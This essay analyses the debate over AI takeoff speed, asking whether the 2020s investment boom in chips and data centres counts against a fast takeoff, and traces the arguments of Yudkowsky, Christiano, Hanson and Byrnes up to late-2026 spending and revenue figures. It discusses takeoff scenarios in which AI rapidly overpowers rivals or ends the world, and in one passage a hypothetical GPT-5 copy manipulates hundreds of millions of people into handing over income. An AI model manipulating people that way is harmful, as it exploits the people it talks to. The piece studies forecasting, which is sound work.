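# How fast-takeoff proponents reconcile the AI investment boom with a sharp jump in capability

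## Why the investment boom is taken as evidence for a slow takeoff

An AI takeoff is the hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last from days to a year or two and would start before AI short of human level had transformed the economy. A slow takeoff would start after that weaker AI had already had a very large economic impact for years. Proponents of both views usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI) near the start of the takeoff. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though authors differ on the exact threshold.

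The argument over takeoff speed goes back at least to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions accumulating over decades. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Scott Alexander (2022) recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and writes that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has since taken over the gradualist side. Christiano set out his case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", though Alexander reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

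Whether takeoff is slow or fast affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, they can see the change coming, test AI systems slightly below human level, and get governments involved. In a fast one, they have to finish the technical safety work beforehand with little evidence to guide them, and whoever builds the first system to take off may control what follows.

Spending on AI chips, data centres, research and company shares has climbed steeply since about 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of total capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres) for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware that year. Critics of the idea of a fast takeoff take this boom as evidence against it. They argue that a sudden jump in capability requires somebody to have left something very valuable undone until the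 last moment, which people seldom do in a field where they are spending so much.

### Fast, slow and discontinuous

Writers have used "fast" and "slow" to mean different things. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could easily be moderate on that scale. He expects the period to be hectic, and he defines it more by the order of events than by how many years they take.

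His test uses world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one year begins, because any one-year doubling sits inside a four-year stretch that also contains a doubling, and practically every takeoff would count as slow if the two intervals could overlap. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff therefore has a middle stage in which the world economy grows for several years at six or seven times its present rate, while the AI responsible is still far less capable than the AI that follows.

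Christiano describes a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky said he instead expected growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, with no 3,000% stage. He accepted Christiano's test of whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, but with a condition. If an AI converting the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. Although economic growth is an odd measure for a world without people, the test does distinguish their views.

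The investment boom doesn't measure whether progress is smooth. A discontinuity is a jump well off the earlier trend of some stated measure, and AI Impacts expresses its size as the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same change. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of a later round of the same debates, gives the example of the Paris Gun from the group's historical survey. Germany used the gun to shell Paris in the First World War, and it fired a projectile more than 40 kilometres into the air, about six times the previous record for any man-made object. It was mostly a failure as a weapon, which shows that a measure can jump a long way without much effect on the world.

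A takeoff can also be fast without any discontinuity, and this case matters more for the dispute. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter from an AI safety textbook, treats speed and continuity as separate factors. Some forecasters build continuity into their models. In the model behind *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capability rises continuously with compute (the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI) and with work on better algorithms, but the forecaster still has to work out how long the takeoff lasts.

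*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that smooth growth in AI can produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's output test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts at 1% of world output and grows smoothly by a factor of ten each year, it is roughly a tenth of the total after one year and about as large as everything else combined after two. World output comes close to doubling in the second year, and no four-year doubling has been completed before that year begins, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff.

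The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasts of AI timelines, joined Christiano and Yudkowsky when their conversation resumed the following week. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI, and that a couple of years is basically what Christiano believes. Christiano ruled out the two-hour end. Cotra suggested that much of the remaining disagreement was about the impact of the systems that come before that step. Investment is relevant to this disagreement because people would be paying for those earlier systems.

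### The argument from investment

The numbered list below gives the strongest version of Christiano's argument. He never set it out as a list himself, and parts of it appear only in the 2021 conversations.

1. People will see AGI coming and will invest heavily in building it.
2. Suppose a project can raise $X for a system able to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody would have found it worthwhile to raise $X/2 for a slightly worse system, able only to transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime.
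3. Dense investment uses up the easy gains, so the best systems improve in small steps.
4. So no project leaps far ahead of its rivals, or of what AI could do shortly before.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about $X/2. Christiano bases this claim on a general observation that, for most things people want to do, it is easier to work out how to do them slightly badly than how to do them well. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will get to the worse version first. The same reasoning applies to earlier steps. Before anyone could raise $X/2, someone could have raised $X/4 for a slightly worse system, and so on back to systems that merely pay their way. Repeated enough times, this reasoning implies gradual growth in capability rather than a sudden jump. Investors need very little foresight for this to happen, because they only have to believe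 in six months of extraordinary profits, not in superintelligence. Christiano makes the same argument about armies, saying that a country that expects a decisive weapon from its AI programme could have spent less, earlier, on a merely large military advantage.

In 2021 he gave Yudkowsky a looser version of the argument. He said he is surprised when $X of research produces something worth far more than $X, but not when it produces far less, or even ten times its cost in a case picked out because it worked. A modest budget that buys control of the world would be about as extreme a return as one could describe, and he thinks returns of that kind are rare.

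Christiano distinguished two predictions about investment. The first is that things on which people have spent little are easier to improve than things on which they have spent a lot. The second is that people will spend enormous amounts on every technology relevant to AGI, until they are limited by the supply of skilled labour. Yudkowsky offered the case of an AI system that only starts to work after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens at the state of the art, where projects have already made the easy improvements. This is probably the plainest explanation in Yudkowsky and Christiano of how investment is supposed to smooth progress.

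Christiano's opponents often point out that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a small change in design made that much difference once, they argue, it might do so again in AI. Christiano answers with the same mechanism. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for a very long time. AI developers do select for usefulness, and they spend money on it. Alexander compares evolution here to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its revenue jumps when it finally opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier.

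Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and his reason has some force. The fact that evolution was selecting for something else explains why the gain didn't come earlier, but not why so few genetic changes could produce so large a gain. He worries because such a large jump exists somewhere in the space of possible minds. Investors can make the approach to it gradual only if there are useful intermediate designs and they find them.

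He also doubts that investors are as alert as the argument requires. During the September 2021 conversations, shares of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer, were falling sharply, several weeks after he had first read about the company's troubles. He asked why, if traders in a liquid market can react that late, anyone should count on wise investors to make the impact of AI early and smooth. This was a reasonable objection in 2021 to the premise that people would see AGI coming and fund it, but the boom has weakened it considerably. Investors did put money into AI, though that is easier than spotting each profitable intermediate system as soon as it becomes possible.

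The argument isn't specific to large language models, which currently receive most of the money. *Foom and Doom 1 Brain in a box in a basement* predicts that the decisive system will come from a different method, but a commenter on the essay replies that most of Christiano's points would apply to that method too. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming processor, someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big chunks of AI research. This applies the $X/2 reasoning to hardware instead of dollars.

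### Innovations and industries

In the second conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that one basic question in his disagreement with Christiano was whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance measure across a large industry. Christiano agreed, and based much of his case on this distinction.

An innovation here is a device or idea that did little or nothing until a few people got it to work. An industry has many firms with large budgets and progresses through many small improvements, as in semiconductors. Christiano claims that an innovation rarely has large effects before it grows into an industry. The Wright brothers' Flyer had to become much better before it mattered for travel, and aviation turned into an industry as it improved. He thinks the Flyer's early uselessness is closely related to how few people were working on it. If that holds in general, many people will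 already be working on a technology by the time it is close to changing the world, and a neglected technology will usually need several more versions before it matters.

In 2021, Christiano thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind current AI, looked like "an absolutely stereotypical industry". Its early prototypes had brought real surprises, especially AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that changed many researchers' minds about the method. Later innovations were less surprising, and more and more of them improved models only about as much as a modest increase in size would. He expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, trains, solar panels or genome sequencing, and he understood Yudkowsky to be saying that it would develop like nuclear weapons.

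Christiano grants that nuclear weapons are the hard case for this view. He treats them as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI, with somebody able to spend $100 billion for a chance at overpowering all rivals. He points out that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that it came from a country that accounted, by his estimate, for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. But he also puts the Manhattan Project at only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending. That figure seems to help the case for a fast takeoff at least as much as his own, because the jump came from a small share of the budget even when the world was spending as heavily on weapons as it ever has.

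Yudkowsky objects that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that nobody could offer much of a jump besides the atomic bomb, but this did not settle the dispute. The AI Impacts survey partly supports Christiano. Across 38 historical trends, the group found ten events that produced large and robust discontinuities, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them, so ten in 38 is not a base rate. One reader of the MIRI debates tried to estimate the base rate and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the rate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. At either rate, jumps are uncommon but still too likely to dismiss when the stakes are this high.

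### What Christiano expected the run-up to look like

In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was going into AI research and development, and another $100 billion or so into computing hardware. He was betting on something more like trillions before the end, and thought accounting problems and a shortage of smart money would keep it from going higher. He expected that Google might spend hundreds of billions on automating AI research, and that chip manufacturers would expand so fast that they bid up the prices of everything they buy. Speculative rises in the valuations of AI companies would, in his view, finance research on a scale that took up a significant share of world output. He estimated that Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and imagined it and its peers at 10 to 20%.

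A week later he gave a similar figure for when AI takes over the work of improving AI. He thought hardware, software, and the research behind them would by then make up perhaps 10 to 20% of GDP. Visiting alien accountants, as he put it, would value the companies involved at 80% of GDP or more.

Yudkowsky asked whether all this money would be invested in hope of profit or come out of profits already earned. Christiano said it would largely be invested in hope of profit, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions as well. But investors could put in trillions while AI earned comparatively little. That would match the spending Christiano expected but not the economic impact, on which his definition of a slow takeoff is based.

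He also said it would already be hard for one project to pull ahead in a field with hundreds of billions of dollars invested, though it could still happen. But his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. The following week he added that a big and accelerating rise in human investment right around the end could make the takeoff faster. On his account, investment smooths progress once it has been in the field long enough to use up the easy gains, but speeds progress up while it is still arriving. Whether the boom is evidence for a slow takeoff therefore depends on how quickly research spending rose as well as how high it went.

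### Which premises are about money

The investment boom is directly relevant to the premise that people will see AGI coming and invest, because that premise is about spending. The premise that dense investment uses up the easy gains is also partly about spending, but it holds only if the money goes to the right places. Investors could fund a thousand projects along one path and none along the next.

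The $X/2 premise holds only if a slightly worse system is worth nearly as much as the better one to people who can put it to use, and a large budget doesn't show that it is. Most of Yudkowsky's objections in 2021 were to this premise. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% of its transactions a year earlier, and that no company with most of Amazon's ideas has a tenth of its market value. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations is close to worthless. Regulators may also keep a working system off the market for years, so a laboratory might have the technology to end the world before it had permission to sell a profitable product it could already make. Christiano and Cotra replied that growth would begin in places with fewer obstacles, such as factories, chip design, logistics and AI research itself. That seems right, but it doesn't settle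 the original question of whether world output would double over four years before something more powerful arrived.

The conclusion that no project will leap far ahead depends on both the claims about spending and the claim about usefulness, so a defender of fast takeoff can accept everything said about the boom and still reject that conclusion. Some defenders say they never predicted underinvestment, in which case the boom does not prove them wrong. Others describe the spending as a bet on future AI that far exceeds what present AI earns or adds to output. Another reply is that the decisive step comes from a method investors overlook, which is how Yudkowsky reads the history of the aeroplane and the atomic bomb. The jump might also happen inside one of the rich laboratories, paid for by the investment that was supposed to prevent it. Yudkowsky also thinks self-improvement has a threshold,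 which money can help a laboratory reach sooner but cannot make the crossing gradual.

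## Did fast-takeoff proponents predict underinvestment?

Defenders of fast takeoff often respond to the boom by saying that they never predicted low investment. Anyone can check this against dated texts, but "predicting underinvestment" could mean several things. Someone might have predicted that the whole AI field would stay poorly funded until shortly before takeoff, that the first project to reach AGI would be small and cheap, or that AI would earn very little before then. The boom contradicts the first prediction. It is weaker evidence about the other two, since a small project can succeed in a well-funded field and spending alone doesn't show what AI earns.

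### Small teams and modest hardware, 2008 to 2014

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over takeoff in late 2008. Hanson, the sceptic, introduced the small budget in the opening posts. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to spend millions on tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation on the order of animal brains or human brains. He added that he would be suspicious if it talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a thing wouldn't behave that way.

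Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people build better ones, and he ran a skilled group on that principle for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. He then asked why anyone should find it more plausible that "a small team of AI minds" would rapidly improve themselves and take over. Hanson was asking how far a few AIs could pull ahead. He wasn't attributing to Yudkowsky a view about how little money their builders would have.

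Hanson included spending in his list of factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field outperforms the others, but neither his list nor Yudkowsky's additions to it forecast budgets. Hanson thought that more competitors would narrow the gap between the best and the second best, which fits Christiano's argument. But he also thought that results vary more when competitors spend more resources before anyone scores them, which would count against the claim that heavy spending keeps rivals close together. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including differences in design and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He said he focused mostly on these two and on how early wins compound, and that they explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

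"Foom", the debaters' word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities, doesn't specify a level of spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Yudkowsky's 2008 writing and describes the scenario as one project's capabilities rapidly outpacing the rest of the world. A project with a budget of a million dollars or a hundred billion could fit that description.

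Yudkowsky went further in June 2011, when he debated Hanson in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Parts of his speech also dealt with cost, which was not in the motion.

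According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a listener's tidied record, Yudkowsky said that "we tend to visualize" a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. In this picture, a team much like the hopeful AGI projects of the time finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. On its own, "visualize" could mean he was only offering an illustration.

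His later remarks in the debate are harder to read that way, because he said what he expected. He expected the critical thing to be the first prototype intelligence that works and "runs on a two gigahertz processor". He thought change would come from somebody building that prototype rather than from a large existing industry reaching some level of quality through many incremental improvements. He guessed that AI was about ten insights away, each roughly the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, and admitted that the guess was intuitive. Explaining why government AI programmes didn't worry him, he said he didn't think people could solve AI by adding staff or computers. He thought it needed a few very good researchers with the freedom to pursue long-term work. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, planned to keep its own most important insights private and hoped that everyone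 else would publish theirs.

I'm reluctant to call Yudkowsky's 2011 remarks mere illustration, and no careful listener would have taken them that way. He was predicting that the decisive project would depend on insight and could run on modest hardware, not that everybody else would spend little. Someone who thinks money can't buy the missing insights has no particular reason to forecast how much people will waste on trying. Still, nobody relying on those remarks would have expected a race to build ever larger data centres.

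Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied. In 2021 he said that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own position was. This is only partly right, because although AI became general with fewer deep insights than he expected, it did so through enormous amounts of computing, which he had said was not the kind of thing the problem needed.

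By 2013, Yudkowsky allowed that the work didn't necessarily have to be done "in MIRI's basement". He said this in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, after saying that he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years later and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the following year, was more careful and didn't commit to either a small or a large project. Bostrom thought a small team or even one person might build the first self-improving AI if the design depended on getting a few basic principles right, but that a system with many parts to tune would probably take a larger project.

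### The scenario that Yudkowsky called "prohibited"

The strongest evidence that Yudkowsky did expect low investment comes from his conversation with Christiano on 14 September 2021. Earlier that day, while commenting on Christiano's essay, he had imagined an exciting result that leads a company's board to go all in and invest $100 million in scaling up its AI. In another scenario, researchers watch an AI rebuild itself, get excited, and give it ten times as much computing time. In both cases, the developers could have spent far more before the crucial result but hadn't.

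The hundred million dollars is for a single project, so it can't fairly be compared with the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 on whole fleets of data centres. Yudkowsky also warned readers not to assume that his view depended on any one of his concrete stories. He offered the self-rebuilding AI only to show that an AI with most of the right technology need not have most of the impact. These sketches show little more than what he regarded as a large sum in 2021.

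The "prohibited" exchange came that night, while Christiano was listing the spending he expected in the run-up to AGI. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that Google might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He said bureaucratic obstacles would stop that spending from producing much economic growth, though he supposed the spending itself could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. When Christiano came to soaring company valuations, Yudkowsky answered that Tesla shares and Bitcoin had also soared, without much effect on housing or steel production.

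Christiano then put the total in the trillions, largely invested in hope of profit, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that it all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and asked for something earlier that they could bet on.

The scenario Yudkowsky rejected included enormous revenues as well as enormous investment. Investors have since supplied much of the money, but AI companies have not earned trillions. If he was objecting mainly to the revenue, the boom is so far consistent with his view. His calm response to the earlier items on the list supports this reading.

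Yudkowsky's next answer counts against it. Christiano suggested that perhaps, on Yudkowsky's model, AI becomes steadily more valuable, investment rises rapidly, "and then one day the AI explodes". Defenders of fast takeoff now say almost exactly this. Instead of agreeing, Yudkowsky replied that investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI made huge profits that bureaucracies failed to prohibit. His example was Bitcoin mining, where people had used large amounts of electricity and graphics chips because regulators hadn't stopped them in time.

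Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he thought investment in AI wasn't already rising rapidly, or meant a rise above some high threshold. Yudkowsky didn't choose between the two, but described a possible case in which a copy of GPT-5 outside OpenAI talks hundreds of millions of susceptible people into giving away much of their income. AI would then be making trillions in profit, and others would invest comparable amounts to compete for those profits. He said this was not his main prediction.

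He had already argued that regulators would block most of the profitable uses of AI. He also claimed that rapid investment mainly follows large profits. Together, these views imply that he thought a large rise in investment was fairly unlikely. He also had the order wrong, since investors funded data centres years before AI earned nearly enough to pay for them. This was a real mistake about spending across the whole field, not just the budget of one eccentric project.

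### What his view allowed

Yudkowsky's other statements from the same month show that his model didn't rule out a boom. Christiano's essay argued against the idea that AGI would arrive as a side effect of other work, and in it he said he expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily. Yudkowsky replied that most of this made him shrug. He had never expected AGI to be a side effect, and he thought the world would end through an explicit AGI project, because AGI is easier to build on purpose than by accident. This answers the charge that he thought nobody would try to build AGI, but it isn't a forecast of heavy spending. In the same passage, he said he expected a research prototype well ahead of anything its makers could sell.

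Later that night, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised. He could imagine self-driving cars, a much better version of the coding model Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions by then. A little over an hour after the "prohibited" remark, he added that a trillion dollars could go into what looked like AI research before the end, with the decisive prototype developed separately.

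In a longer comment the next day, he did not rule out that the first path to AGI would continue an established, profitable line of research with dozens of competitors. He found it imaginable, "though a bit less so", that the path would lie at the very centre of that competition. But he objected to Christiano treating this as the default. AI research would have to become drastically different from what it was in 2021, he said, and anyone who claimed to know that this would happen needed to explain how they knew. He allowed that Christiano might know something he didn't.

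This comment is probably the fairest guide to what Yudkowsky believed. He gave a heavily funded race a lower probability than Christiano did, but not a negligible one. Christiano turned out to be right about funding and competition, as money poured in and many rich competitors converged on much the same approach. Whether that approach leads to AGI is a separate question, and Yudkowsky said at the time that he expected abrupt and fatal results even if it did.

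A week later, Yudkowsky was more open to the idea of heavy spending on hardware. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the chips would be worth more to buyers than they cost. He pointed out that Nvidia's share price had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. Yudkowsky found this "relatively more plausible" than Shulman's other forecasts, partly because it was arguably happening already. He could easily imagine people using vast numbers of AI chips on the fringes of the economy while the rest of it stayed much the same. He expected business as usual in world output until shortly before the end.

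That is a fairly good description of a boom in AI hardware that leaves output almost unchanged, made more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It is the best passage for defending Yudkowsky, but Shulman made the prediction, and Yudkowsky only agreed that it was plausible.

Two smaller remarks in the same transcript count in Christiano's favor, because in both Yudkowsky treated lavish spending as something that Christiano's view predicted and his own merely allowed. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million and said that, on Christiano's view as he understood it, somebody ought to be willing to put $120 million into GPT-4. He didn't deny that this would happen, but he was unsure how much the money would buy. He wouldn't have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 did well on benchmarks but didn't seem much smarter in conversation. Discussing salaries with Cotra, he said that the best or luckiest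 people were already earning a great deal, but that if one particular person he named began to get a base salary of $20 million a year, he would cheerfully call that a narrower prediction of Christiano's world than of his own.

### Later denials

In a later LessWrong thread, one defender made the broader claim that anyone who expected fast, discontinuous progress expected it to come when AI became good enough to do AI research and improve itself. The commenter found the smoothness of progress so far mildly surprising, but said that most of the historical debate had been about something else and that nobody had made particularly strong predictions about this period.

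The claim about strong predictions holds up reasonably well. In 2021 Yudkowsky repeatedly said that his view was compatible with various events but did not require them. He told Christiano he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Rohin Shah tried to summarise the dispute that year and concluded that the two men agreed on basically everything up to the point when, in Yudkowsky's view, the underlying driver of AI's impact suddenly appears.

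"Anyone" is too strong, though. Shulman proposed that huge kinks in the graphs of AI performance on programming or the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely under his model than under Christiano's. He said they would become more probable as the end approached, but didn't mean that they would come within three years.

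Not everyone tied the jump to automated research. Yudkowsky also thought it might come when somebody first built a system with the kind of general intelligence that separates humans from chimpanzees. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made a related argument in remarks that circulated after Christiano's 2018 essay. Soares expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and he expected some of their systems to improve very steeply when they first began to work. He compared this to Google's search engine going from not working to working a little. He thought a new system might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon. Such an AI would presumably be good at AI research too, but the jump would not require earlier AIs to have done any research.

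None of these remarks includes a figure for investment, as a defender can fairly point out. But they show that some proponents expected jumps for reasons that had nothing to do with automating research first.

### The half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote the *Foom and Doom* essay, made a more careful version of the denial in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. Christiano had treated fast takeoff as implying some range of possible AI revenue before takeoff, and had counted the growth of language models as evidence against fast takeoff. Byrnes objected that large language models were not early versions of AGI, and he thought no early versions existed yet. His belief in a fast takeoff therefore gave him no forecast of how much money language models would make, and he thought Christiano was wrong to attribute one to him.

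Byrnes compared this with the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to treat the law as predicting a half-life anywhere between a femtosecond and the age of the universe, and then to count the measured value against it. To find the half-life, a physicist uses other knowledge about nuclei. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast the revenue of language models from what they can do and the size of the relevant markets.

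Christiano replied that this can't be true of a claim about takeoff speed. If AI transforms the world before anyone builds AGI, then takeoff was slow by definition, and AGI matters much less to how people should prepare. Someone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore predicting that earlier AI will have limited impact. They may put the limit somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year, in which case smaller amounts aren't evidence against their view, but some amount has to be. Christiano saw only one realistic way to avoid this conclusion, which was to expect AGI so soon that earlier systems would have no time to become important.

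Byrnes granted that he did expect AI not to transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution unless it was importantly different from current language models. He suggested that language models might level off after having roughly as much impact as the internet or the car. Christiano asked why, in principle, the impact could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion, and Byrnes had no firm answer. But he fairly objected that nobody sensible would ever have predicted that AI would stay below $1 billion a year. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and machines had been doing some of that work badly since the 1990s.

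Christiano's argument is stronger on impact, but the tritium analogy works quite well for spending. A fast takeoff requires that earlier AI not transform the economy. It doesn't similarly limit how much investors spend on chips and data centres in the hope that such AI will. Christiano's best response is that if technology companies mostly reinvest what their AI produces, cost may be a more reliable measure of impact than revenue, because revenue depends on whether transactions happen inside a firm or between firms. The boom would then be directly relevant, but only to the extent that companies fund it with value that AI has already produced for them.

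### Who can fairly use the reply

Byrnes has the strongest claim to this reply. His theory is about a kind of AI that he thinks nobody has built, and it gives no reason to expect investors to ignore language models. He did say that anyone who failed to foresee what language models could do, himself included, should change their mind to some extent, but that concession is about the models' abilities, not investment in them. Bostrom can use the reply too, since he treated the small team as one possibility among several.

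Yudkowsky can fairly say that he always expected somebody to build AGI deliberately, that he thought a large AI industry might come first, and that the scenario he called prohibited included revenues that have not appeared. But he can't fairly claim that he predicted the boom or had no expectations about it. In 2011 he expected a prototype on modest hardware to matter more than a large industry, and in 2021 he thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI first became profitable in ways that regulators couldn't block.

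A few defenders of fast takeoff can't use this reply, because they relied on underinvestment as a premise. One LessWrong writer, arguing for a fairly fast takeoff after GPT-3, reasoned that if AGI arrived within ten years, financial markets must have failed to price it in. Developers could then probably reach AGI just by scaling up what they already had, and progress would be fast when they did. Another user summarised the idea as a world in which the tools for AGI already exist but nobody has decided to build it, so the first project to try gains a long lead. The worry was reasonable, and even Shulman, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about most of this, counted the failure to scale neural networks as far as people could afford in the 2010s as one of the decade's mistakes. But several companies are now trying to build AGI at once, and that particular route to a fast takeoff depended on their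 not doing so.

Even where the reply is fair, the boom is still relevant. Yudkowsky told Cotra that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, because that view had predicted GPT-3's success more narrowly than Yudkowsky's had. By the same standard, the boom is some evidence for Christiano's view because he predicted how investors would behave, even if his opponent never predicted otherwise.

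## Spending has risen faster than revenue and output

Christiano predicted heavy spending on AI, but he also expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built AGI. In his 2018 essay he suggested that AI which was "merely very powerful" might raise growth to about 50% a year, probably some years before stronger AI raised it to 100%. Some defenders of fast takeoff therefore accept that there is an investment boom but point out that AI has not transformed the economy. They describe the spending as mostly a bet on what later AI will do.

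In 2025, a LessWrong commenter looking back at Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Christiano wrote that AI investment and share prices were rising enormously, but mostly through speculation and spending on compute and research, since AI was nowhere near earning trillions. Language models could by then reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they had not had much effect on the economy. The commenter thought that most people in 2021 would have found this combination surprising, and that Christiano had more reason to be surprised than Yudkowsky.

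Another commenter, who had said that nobody had made particularly strong predictions about this period, argued that developers were scaling up AI much faster than AI was producing economic value, and that the gap would widen once AI automated much of AI research. They offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false, and quoted his output-doubling test. If they meant staking two dollars to win one, they thought this at least two-thirds likely. They warned that the details of the bet would be hard to settle, because the world might end before anyone could collect. Christiano had run into the same problem in 2021. He told Yudkowsky "you don't get to win until doom" after proposing a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe.

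World output grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, and US output by between 2 and 3%. This is close to the 3 to 4% that Christiano gave for world growth when he spoke to Yudkowsky. Ordinary growth contradicts the slow-takeoff prediction only if AGI is close. If someone expects AGI in 2028, there is hardly time left for a four-year doubling of output first, so ordinary growth in 2026 nearly settles the test in favour of a fast takeoff. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 learns almost nothing from it, because neither side expected such a doubling while AI was still decades short of human level.

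### Capital expenditure and AI revenue in late 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital assets in 2025, by the Financial Times count. In January 2026 they planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by July the planned total was between $720 billion and $745 billion. At the end of October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Meta had raised the bottom of its forecast, while Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. A Bank of America estimate for the large data-centre companies, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), goes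 as high as $1,163 billion.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its revenue figures come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. By the company's own figures, given in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later.

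OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people. One of them told Bloomberg that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times the figure a year earlier (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors an annualized revenue figure of $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)).

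The table compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 amounts are calculated from the reported growth rates, including Anthropic's statement that its revenue had grown more than twelvefold.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | about $114 billion | over $210 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | under $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
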